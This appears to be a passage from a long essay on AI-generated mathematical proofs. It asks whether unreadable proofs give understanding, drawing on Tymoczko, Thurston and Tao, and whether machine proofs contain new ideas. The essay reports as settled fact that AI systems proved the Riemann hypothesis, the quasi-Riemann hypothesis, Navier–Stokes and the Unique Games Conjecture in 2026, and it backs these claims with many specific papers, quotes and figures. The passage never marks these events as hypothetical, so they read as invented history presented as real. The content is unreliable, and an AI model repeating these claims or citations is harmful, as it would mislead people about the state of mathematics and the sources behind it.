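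Sceptics could dismiss even these results by deciding afterwards that the work had been checkable all along, much as Hofstadter decided that chess had never required thought. To avoid this, they need to say in advance which kinds of work they expect to be difficult for AI. Marcus has named biology, business and robotics, but he has not said how much progress in them would change his mind.

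## Does a proof that no one can follow give understanding?

Marcus complained about the length of the Riemann proof, and many mathematicians who accept the result are also unhappy with the proof. Much of their unhappiness is about what a proof is for. A proof can convince people that a theorem is true without showing them why, even when the proof is only a few lines long.

### Two proofs of one formula

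The whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. One way to prove this is by induction, which means checking the claim for 1 and then showing that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. For n = 1, the formula correctly gives 1. If the formula holds for n, adding n + 1 gives

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

which is the formula for n + 1. So it holds for 2, then for 3, and so on forever.

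Another proof writes the numbers out twice, with the lower row in reverse order:

1, 2, 3, …, n

n, n − 1, n − 2, …, 1

Each column adds up to n + 1, and there are n columns, so the two rows together add up to n(n + 1), and each row adds up to half of that.

A reader can check either proof in a minute, but only the pairing proof shows where the n + 1 and the half come from. The induction confirms a formula that someone already had.

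### What makes a proof explanatory

Philosophers call a proof explanatory if it shows why a theorem is true, not just that it is. Mark Steiner proposed in the 1970s that explanatory proofs are the ones that generalize. In *Sum of the first n positive integers*, Steiner (1999) describes such a proof as being about one member of a family and keeping its central idea when you substitute another member.

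The pairing proof explains its result well. To add 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 + 19, we write the same numbers in reverse order underneath. Each of the five columns adds up to 22, so the sum is half of 110, or 55. The same method gives a formula for any list of numbers with equal gaps. Induction can also prove that formula, but only after someone has found it, which is why Steiner thinks that inductions usually do not explain.

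Steiner's theory does not seem to cover every case. *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation* presents a proof that explains its theorem but does not fit it, and adds that some mathematical explanations are not proofs at all. In *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, D'Alessandro gives the example of Galois theory, which explains why a formula can solve some polynomial equations but not others. He argues that this explanation does not depend on any one proof. If he is right, a new theory might help people understand a theorem even if the theorem's proof stays hard to read.

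Marc Lange has a different argument against induction. The usual proof starts at 1 and works up, so if it explained anything, the fact about 1 would help to explain the fact about 5. But an induction can also start at 5, where the sum is 15, and work in both directions. Going down from n means subtracting n:

n(n + 1)/2 − n = (n − 1)n/2

which is the formula for n − 1. If this version explained anything, the fact about 5 would help to explain the fact about 1. Two facts cannot explain each other, and neither starting point is better than the other, so Lange concludes that neither proof explains.

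Hoeltje, Schnieder and Steinberg reject this argument and defend induction, with qualifications. One way to avoid the circularity is to deny that a general formula explains its own instances. For example, the numbers from 1 to 5 add up to 15 because of those five numbers, whatever is true of other numbers.

Philosophers therefore have no agreed test for whether a proof is explanatory, but the practical difference between the two proofs is clearer. Someone who remembers the pairing idea can work out the formula again and use the idea elsewhere, while checking the induction teaches little beyond the formula.

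### Tymoczko's case against the four color proof

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four color proof was a new kind of proof because nobody could survey it, meaning check it from beginning to end. *The Crucial Role of Proof* (Womack, 1993) sets out the three features he thought proofs ordinarily have. They convince mathematicians, a person can survey them, and someone could in principle write them out as formal proofs. The four color proof was convincing, and most mathematicians believed that a formal version existed, but no one could check the computer's part by hand in a lifetime.

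Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary mathematical genius on Mars. Simon sometimes announces a result, saying that he has verified it but that the proof is too long to give. The other Martians come to trust him and write "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. People on Earth would presumably want better grounds for trust. If they accept a computer's result, it must be because they have evidence that the machine works and that the program is right.

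That evidence comes from engineering and experience. Tymoczko concluded that the four color theorem was the first mathematical proposition that people knew from experience (a posteriori) rather than by reasoning alone (a priori). In his view, accepting it meant allowing experiments in mathematics and changing the concept of proof.

Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, point out that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a whole proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking every step. They make a similar distinction using another philosopher's terms. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if they can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem.

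By these definitions, the four color proof is globally but not locally surveyable. A reader can see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would settle the question, but can't check every configuration. The Riemann proof is harder to survey both globally and locally, because its hardest part is still mostly in Lean.

Ludwig Wittgenstein had used a less demanding idea of surveyability before Tymoczko. Enayat (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that Wittgenstein cared whether people could reproduce a proof and recognize it as the same proof, and did not require it to be short or easy. The four color proof arguably meets that standard, since other people have repeated the computer's work. Appel made a similar defense in 1984, when he called a calculation that any worried reader could repeat "an easily replicable proof".

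### Replies to Tymoczko

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A student who cannot follow a good mathematician's argument does not conclude that it is a proof in some new sense. Likewise, a computer that uses ordinary methods produces an ordinary proof, and worries about mistakes concern whether that proof is correct. Womack similarly argues that whether something is a proof does not depend on whether anyone can recognize it as one.

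Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, agreed with Tymoczko that the computer's work gave partly empirical grounds for the theorem, but denied that this was new, because people have always had to trust calculations. Even someone who uses the pairing proof to find the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 has to multiply 100 by 101, halve the result and trust that they made no slip.

Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, remarks that early critics of the four color proof worried about errors in the code but seemed untroubled by the ten thousand cases that people had checked by hand. Younger mathematicians, however, distrusted the hand work. Appel recalled an early talk at which people over 40 could not believe a proof by computer, while people under 40 could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculation.

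Tyler Burge defended the traditional view in 1998. A mathematician in the middle of a proof may rely on her memory of proving a lemma yesterday without first testing that memory, and doing so does not make her theorem an experimental result. Burge held that people may rely on memory unless they have a reason to doubt it, and that they may rely in the same way on a computer that carries out reasoning they understand. Users need experience to read the output, but their reason for believing the theorem is still the mathematics. Kai-Yee Wong uses Burge's ideas to argue against Tymoczko and against Detlefsen and Luker.

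Burge's approach is disputed. *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* criticizes his related view that people can have a priori grounds for believing what others tell them. Mathematicians' behavior also does not fully fit his account of computers. They ran several independently written checkers on the Riemann proof, as a scientist would repeat a measurement with different instruments.

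But Burge's condition that users understand the reasoning is useful for distinguishing language models from proof assistants. Nobody can say step by step how a language model arrives at a proof, so trusting the model without checking its proof is no better than trusting Simon. People do know exactly what a proof assistant does at each step. Unlike Simon, Alpöge and Claude released the whole proof, so nobody has to take their word for it.

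Mathematicians have mostly settled the argument about certainty in practice, but this has not helped people see why four colors are enough. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe how mathematicians learned to accept large computer proofs by sharing code that others could run and by separating the calculations from the conceptual parts. They think this moved standards of proof toward those of the natural sciences, which is close to what Tymoczko predicted.

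### Thurston on wanting to understand

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that the controversy over the four color theorem reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubt about the proof. He compared it to the experience of people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes, then find that they did not want a list of answers.

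Appel's story about his divided audience suggests there was some real doubt in the 1970s. Thurston's reading fits the later period better. Thomas helped produce the second proof and had no doubt that the theorem was true, but in 1998 he still described it as "not yet fully understood".

Thurston thought that understanding a concept took more than being able to state its definition. The derivative of a function, for example, can be seen as the slope of a tangent line, the speed of a moving object, the best straight-line approximation near a point, or what the graph looks like under a stronger and stronger microscope. Mathematicians move between these pictures depending on the problem. A formal definition keeps what the pictures have in common but loses most of their differences. The same loss is likely when a proof exists only in Lean.

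He also described how much gets lost on paper. One specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, with gestures and drawings. The same proof takes an hour to present in a talk and hours or days to read as a paper of 15 or 20 pages. People outside the specialty may get nothing from any of these.

Mathematicians now frequently quote Thurston's remark that they are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". Avigad's *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) opens with the passage. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people often forget its context, which was Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn's criticism of speculative mathematics. They used Thurston's geometrization theorem, a major result about three-dimensional spaces, as an example. Thurston had given other mathematicians deep insights but never published the full proof.

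Thurston was defending mathematics that people understood before it had a complete written proof, whereas the Riemann result has a complete written proof but came without much understanding. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that Thurston had described what a teacher might want for students and avoided the question of whether published results are reliable. Lean now deals with most of their concern about reliability, so Thurston's concern about understanding is more pressing.

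### Whether the Riemann result counts as a proof

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than Thurston. They argue that for most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true. Other mathematicians could then learn those ideas and check the argument themselves instead of trusting the prover. Formal proofs became the ideal because they guarantee correctness. AI systems can now produce them without making the ideas available to anyone, so De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians may need a new ideal. According to the article's introduction, a proof should be shareable, intelligible and insightful, and the AI proofs have been none of these.

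They are right that people used to understand correct proofs more often. But it would be awkward to define "proof" so that it requires understanding, because a Lean file that was not a proof in November would become one when somebody explained it, even though the file had not changed. It is simpler to say that Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis and that people do not yet understand the proof.

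In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson define a proof's epistemic value as how well it does all the jobs that proofs should do in mathematics. They argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for this value. Kempe's attempt to prove the four color theorem had value despite a fatal mistake, because it contained the method behind every later proof. The proof about Pythagorean triples is correct but has little of this value.

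Some AI proofs do give people insight. Specialists read and rewrote Claude's August paper on the zeros of the zeta function. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues learned even more from an AI proof. They were studying the ways to place a sphere inside certain high-dimensional spaces, and a system built on Gemini proved a simple case. Vakil could follow the proof line by line, and it revealed a structure that showed the team how a much more general argument should go. "The clarity of the argument gave us a new idea," he said.

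### Generating proofs and digesting them

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) describes what is missing more usefully by separating generation, which is finding a proof, from digestion, which is explaining, refereeing, publishing and absorbing it. He says that mathematicians trying to solve a problem want a proof, but also want to know that it is correct, read a clear account of it, and see other mathematicians accept and use it. Eventually they want it in textbooks, in the best form anyone has found, which is rarely the form of the first proof.

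When proofs were scarce, nobody had to separate these goals. A person who solved a hard problem usually learned a technique they could teach, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of progress. AI has sped up generating and checking proofs far more than the rest. Tao expects this to cause "proof indigestion", with correct proofs appearing faster than people can absorb them. By August, a website of Erdős's problems already had dozens of AI-generated proofs. For many of them, no expert had volunteered to vouch for the argument, and some submitters said they were not qualified to do so.

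The Riemann proof fits this pattern. Volunteers verified it almost at once, but people still have no complete account to read. Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. By that rule, Alpöge announced his result too early, because he could not fully explain it himself.

Better writing may not be enough to make machine proofs understandable. Tao says that AI-generated papers tend to cover trivial points at length and new ones only briefly. He also worries about proofs that are too polished. Human authors leave traces of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which help readers see where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he credits that struggle with teaching him how Bourgain thought. Klowden and Tao call proofs without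 such traces "odorless". These proofs can pass every formal test and still leave readers with little sense of why the argument works or where else it might apply.

Tao thinks AI is least suited to the last stage of digesting a proof, turning the result into settled theory, because that depends on mathematicians agreeing on what matters. AI systems seem better at the earlier stages than his essay might suggest. They have already helped people shorten the Riemann proof and write a guide to it.

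### Mathematics with and without AI

Even if AI systems learned to explain their proofs perfectly, Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields Medalist like Tao, would still see a possible loss. He told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians risk losing direct experience of mathematical understanding. He also said that there are infinitely many ways to formulate any piece of mathematics, and that human values guide the choice. Tao's story about Bourgain's paper gives some support to Venkatesh's worry, because Tao learned from the effort as well as from the result. A student who asks an AI for an explanation at the first difficulty may never make that effort.

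The mathematician Weinreich has called for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". Under this proposal, departments would reserve some jobs for people who avoid AI and give more weight to AI-free papers in tenure decisions. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues against this in *Math after AI* (2026). He says it is unclear whether an AI-free paper could cite a result that someone else found with AI. More importantly, he argues, many of the greatest mathematicians cared about applications, and anyone who does cannot ignore correct results just because AI found them.

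Barak does not want to leave mathematics to machines either. Nobody can predict which questions will be useful. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that no one had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity. Cryptography now uses number theory, and GPS uses relativity. Barak thinks it would be unwise to replace human curiosity with artificial research communities, because it might take decades to discover that they were worse.

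He also expects people to keep up with what AI discovers. Relativity and quantum mechanics took centuries of work by brilliant people, and universities now teach both to undergraduates. Better abstractions made this possible, and he expects AI to compress its findings in the same way. People may not follow every step, just as they do not check a computer's multiplication of two large numbers.

The comparison with multiplication is weaker than the one with physics. Mathematicians want insight from a proof, which hardly anyone wants from a product of two large numbers. Enayat describes how Yehuda Rav made this point in 1999 by imagining PYTHIAGORA, a machine that could decide any mathematical statement typed into it. Rav thought that proofs contain methods, constructions and links to other problems that a bare answer lacks. Barak's case therefore depends on AI passing on the methods too. Even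 then, Venkatesh's worry would remain, but it seems to be a reason to protect some kinds of training from AI rather than the whole profession. Tao recommends restricting AI quite tightly in the education of young mathematicians.

### What an unreadable proof shows about its finder

A machine could understand its proof even if nobody else can, just as people who understand a subject well often fail to make themselves understood. Thurston observed that most of the audience at an average mathematics talk gets little from it. People don't take this as evidence that the speaker doesn't understand the mathematics.

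Readers can also understand a result better than the system that found it seems to. In late 2025 five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to look for large values of a quantity related to reordering a list. When they studied the program it produced, they realized the program was building high-dimensional cubes, a structure nobody had noticed in 50 years of work on the subject. They had not asked for cubes, and Quanta Magazine's account doesn't indicate that AlphaEvolve had recognized them.

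The length of a proof is especially poor evidence about understanding, since the second version of the Riemann proof was much shorter than the first. The way AI systems write about their proofs is slightly more informative. Tao complains that AI papers rush past the new parts of an argument. An author who understood the argument would usually know which parts were new, so this is some evidence that the systems did not understand their proofs, though they may have picked up the habit as a matter of style in training.

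Klowden and Tao suggest checking whether a system can coherently explain and defend how it arrived at a proof. If understanding is an ability, as many philosophers think, we have to give the system further tasks to find out whether it understands, even when readers can't follow its proof.

### When opaque proofs become clear

A proof that nobody understands now may be understood later. In *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote that making the four color proof more intelligible would take "more use of the computer --- not less". He wanted a single run of a program that people had proved correct. Gonthier's formal proof later achieved this and made parts of the argument clearer. Formalization also clarified parts of the argument for Scholze's theorem.

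Sometimes a different proof replaces the opaque one. Paul Erdős conjectured that, for any endless sequence of +1s and −1s and any limit, one could choose a step size, add up the terms at that spacing from the start, and eventually get a total beyond the limit in the positive or negative direction. Bellenot's *Color My World* records that a computer settled a special case in 2014 and that Tao later solved the problem without computers. Tao's argument did not explain the computer's proof, but it made reading that proof unnecessary.

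Other proofs have resisted. In 2000 Stephen Wolfram used a computer to show that one equation is enough to generate all of Boolean algebra:

((a · b) · c) · (a · ((a · c) · a)) = c

The dot means "not both". Anyone can check the equation by trying the eight combinations of true and false. Deriving every other law from it is harder, and the computer did so through a long chain of substitutions. Twenty-five years later, Wolfram was still asking the question in the title of his *Who Can Understand the Proof?* EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture is just as hard to follow.

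There may be no short, satisfying reason why Wolfram's equation works. Some theorems could be true just because many details happen to work out, and then neither people nor AI systems would find a better explanation. The Riemann proof looks more likely to be understood. It builds on methods that number theorists have studied for decades, so specialists can start from ideas they already know.

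## Do the machine proofs contain new ideas?

People who think the Riemann proof shows general ability can point to how different its methods were from one another, while sceptics can reply that the methods are old. They disagree partly about the word "new", which can mean at least four things.

A new combination uses known ideas together for the first time. A new construction is an object nobody had found before, such as a shape, a formula or an algorithm. A new technique is a method that people can use on other problems, such as discharging in graph theory. A new concept gives mathematicians something new to study, or a new way of seeing what they already study. Groups, the collections of symmetries behind Galois theory, are an example.

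One result can contain several of these. New concepts are the rarest, and they tend to matter most to later work. Specialists need time to work out what a proof contains, so the best evidence comes from machine results they have already studied in detail.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have known since 1896 that no zero of the zeta function has real part 1 or more, but they could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that the real parts of all zeros are below 1 by at least some fixed amount. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that no zero has real part above 7/8.

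It follows that the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x grows no faster than roughly x^(7/8). At x = 10¹⁶ that is about 10¹⁴, compared with 10⁸ under the full Riemann hypothesis. This bound is much weaker, but for many purposes any fixed exponent below 1 is enough. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

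Xie (2026) outlines the argument in *What the Machine Invented*. It uses the Möbius function μ(n), which is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise μ(n) is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so μ(6) = 1 and μ(30) = −1. If the sum of μ(n) up to x never grows much faster than x^(7/8), no zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part above 7/8. The argument therefore aims to show that the 1s and −1s cancel enough to keep the sum within that bound.

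OpenAI's model multiplied the terms by sextic residue symbols, which record how numbers relate to sixth powers, and did so for a family of symbols at once. Poisson summation, a standard way of turning one sum into another, then produced cubic Gauss sums. Kubota and Patterson had shown that these sums have the symmetry of an automorphic form. That symmetry converts the problem about sixth powers into one about squares, where mathematicians already knew that the terms cancel well on average.

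The proof used only known ingredients. Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology had pioneered some of the techniques, and they published a paper on cubic Gauss sums in 2024. Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", although mathematicians had long expected that one would need new concepts. Xie also rates its central device as a combination, but rates the overall plan as "leaning new". The ratings in Xie's survey come from AI readings, so Dunn's judgment should count for more.

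The argument also quickly became a technique. Within ten days, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) had lowered the boundary from 0.875 to about 0.87496, and *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (Sang, 2026) had lowered it to 0.8748867. These tiny gains show only that other people could use the method. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is better evidence that the argument is a technique, because it extends the approach to a wider class of functions.

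### The unit distance counterexample

Erdős's best arrangement for the unit distance problem was a square grid, scaled so that a frequently occurring distance becomes one unit. Two grid points are √m apart if they differ by a steps across and b steps up, where a² + b² = m. Counting different signs and orders separately, this equation has 8 solutions when m is 5, 16 when m is 5 × 13, and 32 when m is 5 × 13 × 17. Each new prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number of solutions but also makes m larger. The next such prime is 29, so the grid needs about 29 times as many points to double the number of points one unit away from a typical point again.

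The gains keep shrinking as the primes grow. Erdős conjectured that, for any ε > 0, every sufficiently large set of n points has fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs one unit apart.

The AI's construction keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system. Grid points correspond to numbers a + bi, where i² = −1. In suitable larger systems of the same type, a single prime such as 101 breaks into f pairs of factors, and f can be arbitrarily large. Each pair allows a choice, so the number of possible unit steps grows exponentially with f. The number of points also grows exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100ᶠ points and 110ᶠ pairs of points one unit apart. Since log 110 / log 100 is about 1.02, the construction then gives about n^1.02 such pairs among its n points for every f, so the conjecture is false.

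For this to work, the points must not spread out too much as f grows. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in 1964 how to build infinite towers of number systems that meet this requirement, and coding theorists had already used these towers. Another step closely resembles a lemma by Ellenberg and Venkatesh.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and gives a shorter proof. Will Sawin, one of the nine coauthors, explains there why people had missed the construction. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and, like Erdős, use more and more primes. But every such system gives exactly his bound, so people had no obvious reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow, but he found this "a very scary dynamic" that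 often fails.

The nine mathematicians judged the idea differently. Arul Shankar thought the proof showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom called the construction a natural though highly non-trivial generalization of Erdős's. He gave "a moderated yes" to his own question of whether it had taught people something about the problem. In his view, it showed how much number theory can contribute to such questions but introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several experts would have found a proof of the conjecture much richer.

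Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one. Nobody can test this now, because the experts have seen the answer. But, as she says, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. The model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to build a counterexample, even though most experts believed none existed. Looking for one at all may have mattered as much as the model's mathematical ideas.

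People later improved the construction. The shorter proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture but too close to 1 to make a noticeable difference for any set of points small enough to draw. Sawin raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), and Tao then reworked the subject in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026).

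The idea also led to another counterexample, this one to the sum-product conjecture. The conjecture says that, for a large set of n numbers, the number of different sums of two members and the number of different products cannot both be far below n². For example, the numbers 1 to 5 have only 9 sums but 14 products, while 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 have 15 sums but only 9 products. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) refuted the conjecture within weeks of the unit distance result, and Bloom (2026), in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, explains the two constructions together.

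The unit distance result is therefore a new combination and a new construction, and it contains a technique that people have reused. Sawin tried to extend the technique to two related problems, counting distinct distances and finding unit distances in three dimensions, but met serious obstacles in both.

### How much of a hint would an expert need?

Timothy Gowers misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether AI would soon overtake mathematicians, and was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample instead. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He did not claim that this had happened.

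Gowers then suggested a way to measure how much of an idea a proof needs. Imagine giving an expert the shortest series of hints that would let them reconstruct the proof, and count its length k in bits. An expert without the hints could try every possible series, which takes up to 2ᵏ attempts. He therefore proposes a difficulty of roughly

2ᵏ + t

where t is the time needed to finish the proof once the hints are known. Twenty bits of hints would mean about a million attempts, and sixty bits would mean about 10¹⁸.

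For the unit distance problem, the first hint to an expert would be to look for a counterexample. That hint is one bit of information, though Gowers would count it as more because it would surprise most experts. The next hint would be to generalize the standard construction. Sawin suggested a further hint, to use number systems of growing size with primes of limited size. An expert might need more help after that, but Gowers thinks the hints would be fairly short in total. He guesses that an expert would need a good deal more help to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of Erdős's distinct distances problem, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the question.

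Gowers calls this wild speculation, and nobody has counted the bits for either proof. But his measure helps in assessing the claim that AI merely searches. If a proof needs only a short hint, a machine could in principle find it by trying hints one after another. There are too many long hints to try this way, so to find a proof that needs one, the machine must be good at guessing which hints are worth trying.

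Finding a link between two subjects can require a lot of guessing. Suppose mathematics has 35 fields, each with 1,000 standard results. That makes about 600 million pairs of results from different fields. If a machine needed ten minutes to check whether a pair was useful, checking them all would take more than 11,000 years. OpenAI's model produced its original unit distance proof in one attempt. It tried many approaches during that attempt, but it cannot have checked hundreds of millions of pairs.

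A combination can surprise people even when the problem isn't famous. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes another AI solution to one of Erdős's problems. Tao says everyone who had worked on it began with the same standard moves. The language model instead used a formula that was well known in related parts of mathematics.

### New objects and a new algorithm

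A construction can settle a question without explaining much. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to work by Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the original. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and subtracting y² from the first coordinate reverses it.

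In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample found by AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that it is a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere but that it sends three different points to the same place. The map therefore has no inverse, because that endpoint doesn't determine the starting point. Checking this takes one determinant calculation and three substitutions.

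Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that people could check the answer but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". He said this within two days of the announcement, and mathematicians may since have worked out where the map comes from. On that early evidence, the map was a new construction with no clear technique that others could reuse.

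Alpöge and Claude's August proof that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure looks more fruitful. A complex structure is a way to describe each small piece of a space with complex numbers so that the descriptions fit together smoothly. Heinz Hopf asked in 1947 which higher-dimensional spheres have one, and by 1951 mathematicians had ruled out every case except dimension six. Quanta Magazine reports that Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois Chicago has written a clearer version of the argument and expects "a little bit of a zoo" as mathematicians generalize the construction. If he is right, the construction will become a technique as well.

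An influential 1996 paper had argued that no such structure could exist. As with unit distances, a mistaken belief may have kept people from looking. These two constructions are therefore good evidence of an AI system's persistence, but less clear evidence that it can have an idea that people looking in the right place could not have.

The 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 is also a construction, though a more useful one than most. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. Many computer scientists believed that the exponent would grow in proportion to n even for the best algorithm. Anthropic announced an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the algorithm's core without human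 input.

Researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In Gowers's terms, this suggests that experts needed only a short hint once they knew a fast algorithm existed. A short hint can still be very hard to find, and computer scientists had worked on 3-SAT for decades. Whether the algorithm also contains a technique depends on what else people can do with it.

### Looking for a new concept

The Riemann proof seemed the most likely to contain a new concept. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls that as late as October, Tao thought the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested that people and AI systems together might make further progress around 2050. Zador adds that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof.

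Specialists are still studying the proof, so that verdict is provisional, but they now have a written account of the whole argument. Baiying Liu's *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers the hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions in about 700 pages, relying on published results rather than on the Lean code. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models helped with the drafting, reasoning and checking.

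The heart of the written proof is a comparison of two estimates of the same volume, calculated from a family of automorphic forms. Let R measure how much the primes exceed their expected pattern, and let m be the length of the chain of theta lifts. A larger mR pushes the upper estimate down but leaves the lower estimate where it was. The lower estimate cannot exceed the upper one, so mR can be at most some error term E, which gives

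R ≤ E/m

Since m is about √x, R must be very small for large x, which is the kind of limit the Riemann hypothesis requires. The main tools, including theta lifts and volumes of this sort, are all standard. Their arrangement appears to be new, but nobody has yet identified an object or point of view in the proof that deserves to be called a new concept.

The arrangement has already worked on more than one problem. On November 29, nine days after the Riemann announcement, Liu and the company AxiomMath released separate papers proving the corresponding hypothesis for the zeta functions of many larger number systems. Both papers use the same comparison of volumes but carry it out in substantially different ways. Given how much AI can help with such work, this quick reuse does not show that many people have absorbed the argument.

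Zador tried to measure how widely the Riemann proof ranges across fields. He compared it with four other proofs written in Lean, which were OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and three that people had found, including the one for Fermat's Last Theorem. He sorted the steps of all five into 35 fields and counted how often a step in one field used a step from another. The Riemann proof had the highest share of these cross-field links, at 29%. Its steps were also spread most widely, over the equivalent of 12 evenly used fields.

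These figures support the view that the Riemann proof combines an unusually broad range of mathematics. They are rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and the sorting was automatic, based largely on the names of files and results. Two machine proofs are also too few to show how AI proofs differ from human ones in general. A proof's breadth is a poor guide to whether it contains new concepts, since a new concept can come from close attention to a single field.

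Xie looked for new ideas in a larger sample, 38 of the 372 groups of papers that OpenAI released in October, and graded the main devices in each group as new, a new combination, incremental or unclear. Xie found several devices with no known precedent, including one in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Xie also found many cases where the model applied an established method in a new setting, but no new foundational theory on the scale of motives or perfectoid spaces, two concepts that reshaped parts of modern geometry.

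Xie then tried to reuse one of the devices, a lemma from a paper about circuits with three layers of logic gates, and it led to a new result about circuits with any fixed number of layers. Such reuse directly tests whether a proof contains a technique, and is more convincing than a grade.

The grades are weaker evidence because an AI made each initial assessment, the searches for earlier work were incomplete, and Xie chose groups with prominent problems. Some devices may be closely related to older ones that the searches missed. One of the 334 groups that Xie did not examine could also contain a new concept, though less famous problems do not seem especially likely to yield one.

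### How human breakthroughs would score

People also produce far more combinations and constructions, such as Erdős's grid, than concepts. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance result, compares it to Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Both were short, clever arguments that settled well-known problems. Mathematicians admire such work and don't dismiss it as mere search.

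Mathematicians have solved many other problems with the tools that Guth and Katz brought to distinct distances. The same is true of Stepanov's method. Judged by reuse, the quasi-Riemann, unit distance and Riemann results have begun to look like techniques too, though Guth and Katz's tools have been available for much longer. The best human mathematics goes further by changing the questions that other people ask, as Galois's groups and Peter Scholze's perfectoid spaces did. Ord has this kind of work in mind when he ranks creating new fields above proving theorems.

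People who see general ability in the proofs can fairly claim that AI already produces the kind of ideas that make most mathematicians' reputations. Its models connect subjects that few people know well in combination, and other researchers have built on the results. Exhaustive search does not explain this. Gowers would have recommended the unit distance paper for the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. He notes, as Quanta Magazine reports, that it used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he doesn't think any human should get the credit for the solution.

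Sceptics can fairly claim that the models have so far worked with concepts that people supplied. They can add that the problems AI has solved may suit it unusually well, because much of the mathematics already existed and only had to be connected. Litt suspects that more such problems exist than mathematicians had assumed, but he thinks well-known problems in his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, more often need new theory.

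People have been poor judges of which problems need new theory. Many expected both the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis to need it, but it appears that neither did. A machine proof of either would once have seemed good evidence that a machine could invent concepts. The actual proofs are better evidence that combining a wide enough range of old ideas can solve much harder problems than experts thought.

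It is also too early to conclude that the machine proofs contain no new concept. Galois died in 1832, his main work appeared in print in 1846, and mathematicians took decades more to settle on a general definition of a group. Someone reading his papers in the first few weeks could easily have seen only a clever argument about polynomials.

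## Does skill at proof carry over to other reasoning?

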